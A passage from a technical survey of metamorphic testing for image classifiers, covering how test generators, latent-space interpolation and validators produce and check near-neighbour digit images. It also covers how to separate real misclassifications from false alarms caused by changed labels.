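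Riccio and Tonella ran it on two versions of one network, an accurate one that scored 99.11% on the test set and a poorly trained one that scored 84.34%. From each frontier they took 90 misclassified images, nine for each digit, and asked crowd workers to name the digit. The workers gave the original label to 69 of the accurate network's images and 82 of the poorly trained network's. When they named the original digit, their average confidence on a scale from −2 to 2 was 0.46 for the accurate network's images and 1.52 for the poorly trained network's.

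Even a network with 99% accuracy misread 69 images that a person read as the original digit. The other 21 are not evidence of a fault. Some may have become different digits and others may no longer have been digits, but the survey can't distinguish these cases because the workers had to choose a digit from 0 to 9. Only one worker judged each image, so a few of the answers may be mistakes.

The share of images that had lost their label was 23% for the accurate network and 9% for the weak one. We should expect this difference, because a weak network fails on digits that are still easy to read. As a network improves, its remaining failures lie closer to the point where people also hesitate, so a tester has more false alarms to sort out.

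Pixel distance barely registered the difference between the two frontiers. The misclassified images lay on average 10.60 units from a standard printed digit for the accurate network and 10.33 for the weak one, a statistically significant difference but only about 3%. People saw it at once. When pairs of workers compared an image from each frontier, both chose the weak network's image as easier to read in 77 cases and the accurate network's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. (These add up to 100, although the survey had only 90 real comparisons, so the counts may include its ten attention checks.)

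### Mapping failures by feature

DeepJanus finds pairs but doesn't show what the failures have in common. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used the same curves to find which properties of a digit are associated with failure. The tool sorts images into a grid whose axes might be the boldness of the strokes and how far the digit breaks into separate pieces.

The tool picks an occupied cell at random, edits its image slightly, measures the features of the result and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty, the tool stores the new image there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two images brings the classifier closer to a mistake, or further into one. After many rounds, the grid holds the image that the classifier handled worst for each combination of features found.

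People have to choose the axes. Three of the researchers looked at 30 digits and settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, then rated another 600 digits on these features. They then looked for formulas that matched the ratings. Counting bright pixels had a correlation of 0.67 with the boldness ratings, and adding up the jumps between separate pieces had a correlation of 0.90 with discontinuity. The rotation formula reached 0.43, but the best smoothness formula reached only 0.05, so they dropped smoothness. None of the remaining features measures how open a gap is, so a tester who wants to know how far a 3 can close before the classifier labels it an 8 would have to add a feature for that.

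In one-hour runs that started from 5s, DeepHyperion found an average of 1,163 to 7,292 misclassified images, depending on the axes, while DeepJanus found 43. These counts are not quite comparable because DeepJanus discards pairs that resemble those it has already stored, so the number of grid cells with at least one failure is a better measure. DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells with every choice of axes, always more than DeepJanus. But its counts include every image that the classifier no longer labelled 5, even though a person might no longer have seen a 5 in some of them.

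### Mixing two images

A simpler method is to take a source image x₀, choose an image x₁ from another class, and average them pixel by pixel:

x_λ = (1 − λ)x₀ + λx₁.

At λ = 0 the mixture is the source image, and at λ = 1 it is the other image. The tester needs only two images, ideally aligned and of the same size. If a C and an O differ only in the gap, their mixture is a C whose gap has brightness λ.

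Most pairs differ almost everywhere, though, and their mixture looks like a double exposure. *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) includes a mixture of a 2 and a 5 in which both digits are easy to recognise. Such an image is invalid rather than ambiguous, since it plainly shows two digits and a person doesn't write one on top of the other.

The tester also can't infer from λ what people will see. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, showed 81 people 2,070 mixtures of small photographs from CIFAR-10, named the two classes in each, and asked for the proportions. The typical answer followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near the two originals and quickly in between. Answers for individual images could be far off the curve. People judged one equal mixture of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and an equal mixture of a car and a bird to be 87% car.

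The participants knew which two classes to look for. Someone who had to name the object without that help might give a third answer, or none. The study therefore shows that λ is a poor guide to the label but doesn't provide a better one.

Software may not catch the bad mixtures either. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) describes a model that estimates how probable each image is and rejects any below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every mixture of two classes it was given, but only 78.6% of the real test images.

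### Moving through a latent space

A generative model is a program that has learned to produce new images resembling its training images. One type, the autoencoder, consists of two neural networks. The encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D turns such a list back into an image. The space of these lists is called the latent space. Similar images tend to lie close together in it, so moving a short distance from an image's list and decoding the result often produces a small, plausible change, such as a slightly rounder loop.

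To make a near neighbour of x, the tester encodes x and an image a from another class, moves a fraction α of the way from one to the other, and decodes the result:

T(x) = D(E(x) + α(E(a) − E(x))).

This requires a trained autoencoder and the two images, although a random direction can replace the second image. Encoding and decoding an image changes it slightly even when its encoding isn't moved, so the fair comparison is with D(E(x)), not the original scan.

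*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) presents ARGUS, a tool that mixes a small share of another class's latent features into an image. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) introduces LATTE, which moves each source image in directions set by examples from other classes. Many of LATTE's images stayed close to their sources, as measured by distance in a space of learned features. That distance may follow human judgement better than pixel distance does, but it doesn't establish an image's correct label.

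The path between two classes can also run through a third. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, give the example of an autoencoder in which the line from the 0s to the 7s crosses the 4s, so an image from the middle may be a clear 4. They avoided this by training each autoencoder on only two classes. They trained 20 for each of the 45 pairs of digits, or 900 in all.

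Weiss and his co-authors point out that in some parts of the latent space a small step visibly alters the image, while in others a long step barely changes it. Setting a maximum step length therefore doesn't ensure that all the results are equally close to their source images.

Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, generated test images without a source image. Their method assumes that realistic images lie on or near a manifold, a surface of few dimensions inside a larger space. They described each digit with a latent vector of 32 numbers instead of 784 pixel values, and trained a decoder to draw a digit from a latent vector and a label. Their program picks a label and a vector, draws the image, runs the classifier, and keeps the image if the prediction differs from the chosen label and the vector is not too close to an earlier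 one.

This test compares a prediction with a requested label rather than with another prediction, so it is not metamorphic. But the correct label can be uncertain here too, because a requested 4 may look like a 9 if it is generated from the part of the latent space where 4s and 9s overlap.

Byun and colleagues picked the vector either at random or by searching for images that made the classifier uncertain. The search had a second term that kept the vector near the centre of the space, where images tend to be realistic. They gathered 1,000 misclassified images in each run, then had people discard those that were unrealistic or didn't match the requested label. The table compares the results with those of DeepJanus.

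| Method | Images | Misclassified images checked | Label accepted or recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, accurate network | digits | 90 | 77% |
| DeepJanus, weak network | digits | 90 | 91% |
| Latent space, random | digits | 1,000 | 66% |
| Latent space, search | digits | 1,000 | 31% |
| Latent space, random | clothing | 1,000 | 69% |
| Latent space, search | clothing | 1,000 | 54% |

The search for uncertainty needed only 3,324 digits to find 1,000 misclassified ones, while random drawing needed 300,256. But measuring uncertainty is slow, so the search took 18 minutes and random drawing took 6. More than two thirds of the digits the search found were also useless, because the images that make a classifier most uncertain are often images that people can't read either.

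DeepJanus's workers had to name the digit without help, while Byun's checkers saw the requested label and only had to accept or reject it. Byun's task should have made acceptance easier, yet its latent-space images did worse than DeepJanus's. Editing strokes may keep digits more lifelike, but the two studies also used different classifiers and selected their images differently.

Checking cost 1.7 seconds per digit, or about 28 minutes for 1,000, which is longer than either method took to generate them.

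An autoencoder learns from ordinary training images, so nobody has to define strokes or choose features. But Byun and colleagues could not reliably generate realistic images for CIFAR-10 or for photographs of a runway, and many of their reconstructed CIFAR-10 objects were too blurred to recognise. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, describes DeepTheia, which builds feature maps like DeepHyperion's but extracts the features automatically. It alters the images with a newer type of generator, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps. She tested it on photographs as well as digits.

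### Finding a neighbour in a dataset

A large collection of scans may already contain two images that are nearly the same. The tester takes a source image, computes its distance to every other image, skips exact duplicates and uses the closest remaining image as the follow-up. Even a collection of 10,000 images has only about 50 million pairs, which a computer can easily compare. The method needs only the collection and a distance measure. Both images are real scans, so validity is seldom a problem.

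Comparing the classifier's predictions for two images is useful mainly for unlabelled collections. If both images already have labels, the tester can check each prediction against its label.

The usual failure here is that the nearest image differs in the wrong way or is not near at all. Moving a stroke sideways by one pixel changes the image by a pixel distance of 6.3, while closing the gap in a C changes it by 2.45. Matching by pixel distance will therefore often pair characters with similar position and thickness, even when they differ in the gap that separates two classes. Centring the characters first and measuring distance in a latent space both help.

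Searching by distance can only find images already in the collection, and images between two classes are scarce. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 digits in the MNIST test set of 10,000 about which a classifier was most uncertain. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous, and just a few of those to be clearly so. They may have missed ambiguous digits about which the classifier was confident, but there are evidently not many to find. Because of this scarcity, most testers who want such images generate them.

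### Why testers accept the uncertainty

Adding noise to an image of a C tests whether a classifier can still recognise the letter. It rarely tests where the classifier separates Cs from Os, because noise almost never makes a C look more like an O. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) separates these two aims into robustness testing, which uses changes that preserve an image's meaning, and generalisation testing, which looks for new but valid images near the boundaries between classes. A classifier that labels every C with a narrow gap as an O could pass thousands of noise tests if all the noisy Cs had wide gaps, but a few near neighbours would reveal the error.

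Some near neighbours, such as an image halfway between a C and an O, have no single correct label, so neither answer is a mistake. Weiss and colleagues call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a real chance of being correct. Ambiguity in this sense depends only on the task, whereas the point at which a prediction changes depends on the classifier. If a classifier puts its decision boundary in the wrong place, it will misclassify some images between that boundary and the ambiguous ones, even though people can read them easily. The tester wants to find these images, but they are mixed with ambiguous ones, and only a person looking at them can tell which is which.

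The other reply is that generated images may be unlike anything the classifier will meet in use. Weiss and colleagues have some evidence for this. They generated digits meant to be ambiguous between two classes and gave them to networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits. The networks' two most likely answers were the two intended digits for only 32% of the images. When the training data also included generated images of this kind, the figure rose to 95%. Much of the original difficulty apparently came from the networks never having seen such images, rather than from the images' ambiguity.

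Byun and colleagues count failures on unrealistic images as false alarms when the concern is normal operation rather than deliberate attack. Dola (2023) similarly argues in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that methods that alter pixels without checking whether the resulting images are valid waste testing time and make a test suite look more thorough than it is. She instead looks for rare but valid images by sampling combinations of latent features that seldom occur together.

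Rare images can still matter. If 18 in every 10,000 digits are possibly ambiguous, a system that reads a million similar digits a day will process about 1,800 of them. But because the tester chose near neighbours for their difficulty, a classifier that fails on 20% of them could still have a failure rate far below 1% on ordinary mail or forms.

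## Checking the label and interpreting a changed prediction

When a classifier's prediction changes, the tester has to check what the follow-up image shows before concluding that the classifier is wrong. If the original image showed a 3, the follow-up may still show a 3, may now show an 8, or may no longer show a digit.

### Validity and label preservation

An image is valid if people can still recognise it as an input of the task, even if its correct label has changed. For example, fully closing both gaps in a 3 produces a valid image, but its correct label is now 8. If noise makes the 3 unrecognisable as a digit, the image is invalid and has no correct label to compare with the classifier's prediction.

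Many ordinary programs check whether their input is valid. A square-root function, for instance, can reject a negative number. An image classifier accepts any array of numbers of the right size, so an invalid follow-up image always gets a prediction. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and names an animal. If the prediction for the invalid image differs from the one for the source image, the test reports a violation, but the tester learns nothing from it about real inputs.

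Checking validity and checking the label may require different people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company whose software detects damage to power-line equipment. The company had used a generative model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs. Two trained labellers could reject images with missing equipment or nonsensical snowflakes, but they couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked, so the company's experts had to check that. If the crack has vanished, the image may still be believable as a photograph, but its correct label has changed.

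### What people see in generated images

Riccio and Tonella measured both properties on images from five generators, programs that alter or create images until a classifier makes a mistake. They used the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the SVHN dataset of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet photographs. Each image was meant to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, but the classifier had given it a different label.

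They recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each image. Participants could choose a label or an option such as "not a handwritten digit", which the earlier DeepJanus survey lacked. Each survey also contained one image with an obvious answer, to catch people clicking at random. The table gives the results for digits and house numbers. "Label kept" is a share of the valid images.

| Generator | What it alters | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept |
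|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels (brightness, patches) | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels (faint noise) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | traced strokes | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

People recognised 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images as house numbers, but still saw a 5 in only 9% of those. Averaged over the five generators, 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. On ImageNet, between 83% and 100% of the valid images kept their label, though this is based on only 20 images from each of four generators.

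DLFuzz's noise probably did not cause the whole 50%, because faint noise should not turn half of all 5s into other digits. House-number photographs are small and often include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may well have misread some of the originals too. A tester can check this by having people label the source images in the same survey, without telling them which images are versions of the same photograph.

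The percentages also leave out images in which only one of the two people saw a digit. These made up 24% to 32% of the house-number images, depending on the generator, so the results apply to the clearer images.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three types of generative model: variational autoencoders, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The five tasks were recognising digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 objects, ImageNet teddy bears and ImageNet pizzas. For each image, a search program changed the latent vector at random, kept the versions that brought the classifier closest to a mistake, and stopped at the first misclassification. Again, two people judged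 each image, 364 in all.

They ran the search with two step sizes. With the larger one, it produced 1,104 misclassified images across all models and tasks. Both judges accepted 687 of these as valid, and 363 kept their label. Only about a third of the apparent failures were therefore confirmed mistakes. (An image on which the judges disagreed counts against validity here, whereas Riccio and Tonella left such images out.)

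No model was best on every dataset. With the larger step, the adversarial network produced 42 valid digits that kept their label and the diffusion model produced 12, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial network produced 5 such images and the diffusion model 37. Maryam and colleagues claim a 32-fold advantage for diffusion models on CIFAR-10, but the advantage in these counts is about sevenfold. They also found no clear evidence that a tenfold larger step makes images less likely to be valid or keep their label. That may hold on average, but among the diffusion model's valid house numbers, the share that kept their label fell from 15 of 26 to 4 of 22.

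### Automated validators

Having people judge validity is slow and expensive, so researchers have written programs to do it. DAIV and SelfOracle, the two that Riccio and Tonella tested, both train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct similar images well and usually does worse on others, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is invalid.

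To set its threshold, DAIV needs a second set of images that clearly don't belong to the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. It picks the value that best separates these from images that do belong. SelfOracle needs only the training images. It fits a gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors and sets the threshold from the tester's choice of what share of ordinary images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

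On average the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on 78%, but some results were very poor. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so an autoencoder trained on them has never seen background noise. Of the 99 noisy DLFuzz digits that both people accepted, DAIV accepted only 40, while SelfOracle accepted all of them. (The paper's summary table gives 37% and 85%, which don't match these counts.) A tester who used DAIV to screen a noise test would discard more than half of the good follow-up images.

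DAIV did even worse on DeepXplore's digits. It accepted 28 images, of which people rejected 18, and it rejected 65 images, all of which people accepted. DeepXplore's brightness changes sometimes left an image almost entirely black or white. DAIV may have accepted these images as digits because its autoencoder could easily reconstruct a nearly blank image.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. People agreed on 10 of the Sinvad images and rejected 4 of those, saying they showed no real object. The training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder learned to rebuild almost any texture, including an incoherent patchwork.

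Even a perfect validator of this type would not check the label. It compares an image with the whole training set, so it would accept a good 8 as well as a good 3. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, and 91% of those that people judged valid no longer showed a 5.

To check the label, a program has to compare the follow-up image with its source. Ghobari and colleagues use HiL-TV, which computes 13 similarity measures for each pair, including the visual information fidelity that Hu and colleagues used. People first mark some pairs as acceptable or not, and an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, is trained on those pairs. The classifier then classifies the remaining pairs, and HiL-TV keeps the results with confidence above a threshold. When no remaining pair is above the threshold, a person marks a small random batch, the classifier is retrained, and the cycle repeats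 until no pairs remain.

They tested HiL-TV on 6,493 pairs from the power-line company and 1,574 CIFAR-10 pairs from Hu and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 pair counted as valid if people gave the same answer, car or not car, for both images, so this part of the experiment measured label preservation. HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the power-line pairs or 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. To reach 99%, people had to label 43% of the power-line pairs or 82.1% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. In a separate comparison with two older methods, each based on a single measure, HiL-TV averaged 97.0% accuracy, at least 12.9 percentage points more than either.

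The 96% and 99% figures include the pairs that people labelled, which always counted as correct because the experiment took those labels from the known answers. On CIFAR-10, all the mistakes in the 96% result must therefore come from the 51.2% of pairs that the program judged, an error rate of about 8% on those pairs. A program that called every CIFAR-10 pair valid would have been right 80.7% of the time.

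### How many violations are false alarms

Suppose a tester applies a transformation to many source images, without choosing them by their predictions, and discards any invalid results. Let q be the share of pairs whose correct label changed, so that q = 1 − p in the earlier notation. Let a be the rate of changed predictions among pairs that kept their label, and b the rate among pairs that did not. A changed prediction comes from one group or the other, so the overall disagreement rate is

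D = (1 − q)a + qb.

The first term counts real mistakes and the second counts false alarms, which make up a share qb/D of all violations.

For example, let a = 0.02 and b = 0.90. The classifier then changes its answer on 2% of the pairs where it shouldn't, and on 90% of those where it should. The table shows what happens in 10,000 pairs.

| q | Violations from real mistakes | False alarms | Share of false alarms | Changed labels missed |
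|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 9 | 4% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 90 | 31% | 10 |
| 0.03 | 194 | 270 | 58% | 30 |
| 0.10 | 180 | 900 | 83% | 100 |

As q rises, the number of real mistakes hardly changes, but false alarms increase and become the majority once q exceeds a/(a + b), which is about 2.2% here. Improving the classifier also raises the proportion of false alarms. At q = 0.001, reducing a from 0.02 to 0.002 leaves 20 real mistakes and the same 9 false alarms, so the proportion of false alarms rises from 4% to 31%.

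The last column is q(1 − b), the share of pairs in which the correct label changed but the prediction did not. These are the cases of excessive invariance. They all pass the equality check, so examining the violations more closely will not uncover them.

qb slightly overstates the false alarms. If a 3 becomes an 8 and the classifier predicts 3 and then 5, the prediction should have changed, but 5 is still wrong.

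The tester sees only D and can't work out q, a and b from it. A D of 4.64% could mean that no label changed and the classifier failed on 4.64% of the pairs, or it could be the third row of the table. But an upper limit on q is enough for a lower limit on the mistakes, since b cannot exceed 1:

(1 − q)a ≥ D − q.

If inspection shows that q is at most 3%, a D of 4.64% means that at least 1.64% of the pairs expose a real mistake. With the same limit on q, a D of 2% would not establish any real mistakes, because changed labels could explain every violation.

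Riccio and Tonella's percentages can't be used to estimate q either, because they showed people only images that the classifier had already misclassified. The percentages give the share of violations that were real. A low percentage can mean that the generator often changes labels, or that the classifier seldom fails when the label stays the same.

A validator has to be very accurate to keep most violations from being false alarms. In Ghobari and colleagues' comparison, 96.7% of the pairs that HiL-TV accepted were truly valid on average, compared with between half and four-fifths of the pairs in their raw data. But if the remaining 3.3% of accepted pairs all had changed labels, the same arithmetic with a = 0.02 and b = 0.90 gives a false-alarm share of about 60% of the violations.

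### Relabelling the pairs

The most direct way to settle a violation is to ask people for the correct labels. They should see the source and follow-up images separately, without the classifier's predictions, and have the option to answer "no digit". The table lists what can happen when the source image is a 3.

| People's label for the follow-up | Predictions, source then follow-up | Interpretation |
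|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 8 | real mistake |
| 8 | 3, 8 | false alarm |
| 8 | 3, 5 | real mistake, although a change was correct |
| 8 | 3, 3 | excessive invariance, which the equality check passes |
| some say 3, some say 8 | 3, 8 | no verdict |
| no digit | 3, 8 | invalid image, discard |

If people relabel only the violations, they can remove the false alarms but will never find the cases in the fourth row. To find those, they also need to label a sample of the pairs that passed, especially for near-neighbour changes, where q may be large.

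After relabelling, the tester can compare each prediction with its label and no longer needs the metamorphic relation for those images. The tester used the relation to select, from many thousands of images, a few hundred that were worth checking by hand.

### Tolerant comparison

The tester can also loosen the comparison by accepting outputs that are close enough for the purpose instead of requiring identical ones. Murphy's group introduced this approach, called Heuristic Metamorphic Testing, in *Automatic System Testing of Programs without Test Oracles* (2009) for programs whose outputs can vary slightly without being wrong.

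Labels have no obvious distance between them, since 3 is no closer to 4 than to 8 as a reading of an image. But most classifiers also produce a confidence for each label, and the tester can compare these confidences before and after the transformation. If light noise lowers the confidence in 3 from 0.51 to 0.48 and raises the confidence in 8 from 0.47 to 0.50, the prediction changes, but each confidence moves by only 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.1, this pair of images passes. A pair whose confidence in 3 falls from 0.99 to 0.60 fails, even though the prediction is still 3.

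The tolerant comparison helps with output-preserving noise, where large changes in confidence are suspicious, but it does little for near neighbours. If a 3 has really become an 8, a good classifier's confidence should change a lot, and the tolerant comparison flags that change just as the strict one does.

For near-neighbour changes, the tester can instead accept more than one label. If the gaps of a 3 are partly closed, for example, the tester can accept 3 or 8 but not 5. Nobody then has to decide whether the image shows a 3 or an 8. But the test will miss a classifier that labels a 3 as an 8 as soon as the gaps narrow slightly, which is often the fault the tester was looking for.

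### Statistical tests over many pairs

A tester can also judge the overall rate of changed predictions instead of each pair. Suppose the requirement allows predictions to change on at most 2% of pairs, and 35 of 1,000 change. At a true rate of 2%, we would expect 20 changes with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 35 is more than three standard deviations above the expected number. The tester can reject the claim that the classifier meets the requirement without knowing which of the 35 predictions are wrong. Whether the excess comes from mistakes or from changed labels still depends on q.

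Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, use statistics for a different reason. They look for programming errors in the code that trains a classifier, but training starts from random weights, so the same code produces a slightly different classifier each time. A single changed prediction may therefore reflect only different starting weights. Fixing the random numbers often isn't enough, because parallel calculations on graphics processors can vary between runs and some functions in PyTorch, a widely used library, have no repeatable version.

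Their method trains the network several times, collects results on the source and follow-up images, and uses statistical tests to decide whether the two sets of results have the expected relation. They wrote seven such relations for two networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then planted errors in the code. The relations exposed 85.71% of these errors. This is good evidence that the method can find errors in training code. It doesn't show how well the same tests would find a finished classifier's weakness to noise, because the planted errors were in the program and a classifier can have that weakness without any programming error.

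### Relations as hypotheses

*Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, describes metamorphic exploration, in which a relation can be a guess that a user wants to try out. In one example, a student searches Google for American inventors in English and then in Chinese, expecting similar lists. The lists differ a great deal, and Thomas Edison comes first in one but is missing from the top five in the other. The difference isn't necessarily a fault, and the student has learned that the language of the query matters and can use either list or both.

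Zhou and colleagues also tested the relation that a face detector should find the same faces in a photograph and its mirror image. On 400 portraits, each showing one person, Facebook's detector broke the relation twice, a detector in the free image-processing library OpenCV broke it 23 times, and the one in the commercial mathematics package Matlab broke it 44 times. Matlab's makers reproduced the problem and replied that their ready-made detectors are not always sufficient for a particular application.

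The mirrored portraits preserve the correct answer, so their violations show mistakes. Treating the relation as a hypothesis is more useful when nobody knows in advance whether the transformation preserves the correct answer. For example, a tester might guess that closing the gaps of a 3 by one pixel never changes the prediction. If the violations all come from digits with gaps of two pixels or less, the tester has learned where the classifier switches from 3 to 8. People can then label a few of those digits and decide whether it switches at a reasonable gap width.

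### When the same image gets different predictions

Some classifiers can give different answers to the same image, although the discussion so far has assumed they don't. Some add random changes to the image before classifying it, some leave a random component of the network switched on, and an online service may send two requests to servers running different versions. Zhou and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in Google Maps, where two servers returned the same number of results for only 25 of 58 identical searches.

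Suppose a classifier labels a clean 3 as 3 in 90% of runs and as 8 in the other 10%. Two runs on this image agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they disagree 18% of the time. If the tester adds noise that has no effect, 18% of tests will still show a violation. The tester therefore has to run the unchanged image repeatedly first to measure how often the predictions disagree without any transformation.

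One baseline is not always enough, because the transformation may also change how variable the answers are. Say that a slight blur makes the classifier answer 3 every time. The source and follow-up predictions then differ in 10% of tests, which is below the baseline of 18%, although the blur clearly did something. The tester should run both images repeatedly and compare their disagreement with the average of the two baselines. If the classifier gives label k with probability P(k) on the source image and Q(k) on the follow-up, then

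disagreement between images − average disagreement within images = ½ Σ (P(k) − Q(k))².

The right-hand side is zero only if both images get every label equally often. For the blurred 3, it is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01.

The order of the runs also matters if the system may change during the test. Zhou and colleagues used Google's video analysis service on a 39-second film of five objects, played forwards and backwards. The service detected a knife in the reversed version with 72% confidence and none in the original. They tested only one film, but they alternated the two versions several times and got the same result each time, so a random fluctuation or an update between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

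A tester can reduce the variation by taking the most common answer from several runs. With five runs per image, the clean 3 comes out as a 3 about 99% of the time. But users normally get one run, so one in ten would still receive an 8. The tester should report that instability separately, since it is a problem even if no transformation makes it worse.

### Whether a relation with exceptions is still a metamorphic relation

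Researchers disagree about whether "metamorphic relation" should cover expectations that sometimes fail for a perfect program. The usual definition excludes them because it admits only necessary properties. Zhou and colleagues follow this definition for ordinary metamorphic testing, where the tester must ensure that the relation is valid. They drop the requirement only in exploration, because a user may try anything.

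The argument for the strict definition is that every violation then proves a mistake. The method became popular because it finds mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer. If a relation has exceptions, a person must label the images to tell which violations are mistakes, which brings back the oracle problem. The number of violations also no longer shows how many mistakes there are, since 464 violations in 10,000 pairs could include 464 mistakes or fewer than 200. The tester can sometimes remove the exceptions with a precondition, such as a minimum gap width, which gives a relation that covers fewer images but is dependable.

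Defenders of a looser definition can reply that hardly any relation for images would meet the strict one. Even light noise will fail to preserve some faint or cramped digits. Only the exact relations would remain, and they test very little. *Dynamic Transformations* (2024), a software tester's article on metamorphic testing for AI, quotes the view that every oracle is fallible and can only suggest that there may be a problem. An unreliable relation can also save a lot of work. In the third row of the false-alarm table, 42 of every 100 violations are real mistakes, whereas only about 2 of every 100 pairs picked at random would contain one, not counting pairs where the classifier gave the same wrong answer twice.

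The strict side is right that a violation proves a fault only if the relation has no exceptions, but testers also need relations that do have exceptions. What these are called matters little as long as the tester says which relations have exceptions and reports their violations separately. If the tester adds 20 violations from light noise to 270 from partly closed gaps and reports only the total of 290, a developer can't tell how many are likely to be mistakes.

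## Character and digit images

Light noise leaves almost any clear character readable, so a tester can use the same relation for all of them. The effect of rotating, mirroring or thickening depends more on the character. An upside-down 8 is still an 8, an upside-down 6 is a 9, and an upside-down 4 isn't a digit.

### The ten digits

The table shows how people would probably read ordinary handwritten digits after a 180-degree rotation, a left-right mirror reflection, or a change in stroke thickness large enough to close a gap or break a line.

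| Digit | Half-turn | Mirror | Much thicker strokes | Much thinner strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | solid blob | broken ring |
| 1 | 1 if a plain stroke | 1 if a plain stroke | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 in some styles | no digit, or 5 | 2 | 2, or pieces |
| 3 | no digit | no digit | 8 | 3, or pieces |
| 4 | no digit | no digit | 9 if the top was open | 4, or pieces |
| 5 | 5 in some styles | no digit, or 2 | 6 | 5, or pieces |
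| 6 | 9 | no digit | 6 with a filled loop | 5 if the loop opens |
| 7 | no digit | no digit | 7 | 1 if the bar disappears |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | solid blob | 3 if the left side breaks |
| 9 | 6 | no digit | 9 with a filled loop | 4 if the top breaks |

The effect of rotating or mirroring a 2 or a 5 depends on how the digit is written. On a pocket calculator's display, both look the same after a half-turn, and mirroring either one produces the other. Handwritten 2s and 5s may not have either property, so a tester who wants a dependable relation for these digits should restrict the source images to one typeface.

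The answers also depend on the labelling rules. The table counts a mirrored 4 as no digit, which suits a bank that reads cheques. A school that collects young children's handwriting might tell its labellers to write down the digit the child meant, and then a mirrored 4 is still a 4. A rule can also keep the label the same after a half-turn. Some sets of numbered balls have a line under the 6 and the 9 to show which way up to read them. If the labellers follow that line, an upside-down 6 is still a 6.

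Under the ordinary rules, a tester can still test with 180-degree rotations without labelling any images. If the classifier predicts 0 or 8 for the source image, it should predict the same digit for the rotated image, and if it predicts 6 or 9, it should predict the other of those two. The tester skips pairs where the source prediction is any other digit. A violation then proves that at least one prediction is wrong, provided that every real 0, 6, 8 and 9 in the collection clearly reads as the expected digit after rotation. This holds even if the source image was a 3 misclassified as an 8, because the first prediction was already wrong.

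Mirroring is a common way to produce extra training photographs, since a mirrored cat is still a cat, but mirroring a letter can turn b into d or p into q. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) nevertheless used random horizontal flips to train networks on 156 classes of handwritten Tamil characters. All nine networks scored above 95% on clean images, so the flips evidently did little harm to their accuracy. But a network trained this way has learned to give a character and its mirror image the same label, so it may well pass a mirror test whether or not a Tamil reader would accept the mirrored character.

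### Thicker and thinner strokes

People write with different pens, so a moderate change of stroke thickness should preserve the label. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) makes such changes to MNIST digits. Its program enlarges a digit to 112 by 112 pixels, turns it pure black and white, and finds the centre line of the strokes. It calculates stroke thickness as twice the average distance from that line to the edge. It then thickens the strokes by adding a border or thins them by removing one, and shrinks the digit back to 28 by 28 pixels.

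Thickening doubles the stroke width t, so the strokes grow by about t/2 on each side and any gap narrower than t closes. A 3 whose openings are narrower than its strokes therefore becomes an 8. Thinning removes 70% of t, or 0.35t from each side, so any part of a stroke thinner than 0.7t disappears. If the writer pressed lightly on the left side of an 8, thinning may leave a 3.

Castro and colleagues report that most of the thinned and thickened digits look very plausible, and suggest using them as training data. Plausibility isn't enough for a metamorphic test, because an 8 made from a 3 can also look plausible. The tester can apply the arithmetic as a precondition and use only digits whose openings are wider than t and whose strokes are at least 0.7t thick everywhere. Some extra margin is sensible, because shrinking the image afterwards blurs narrow gaps.

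The Tamil benchmark thins strokes by another method. The program reduces each character in a 64 by 64 pixel image to a skeleton one pixel wide, then redraws it with strokes 9, 7, 3 or 1 pixels wide. Thinning to a skeleton is meant to keep connected strokes connected, so weak strokes should survive. But redrawing gives every stroke the same width, so "stroke thinning" can also thicken or merge strokes. At the mildest setting, a stroke that was originally five pixels wide becomes thicker, and two skeleton lines nine pixels apart merge.

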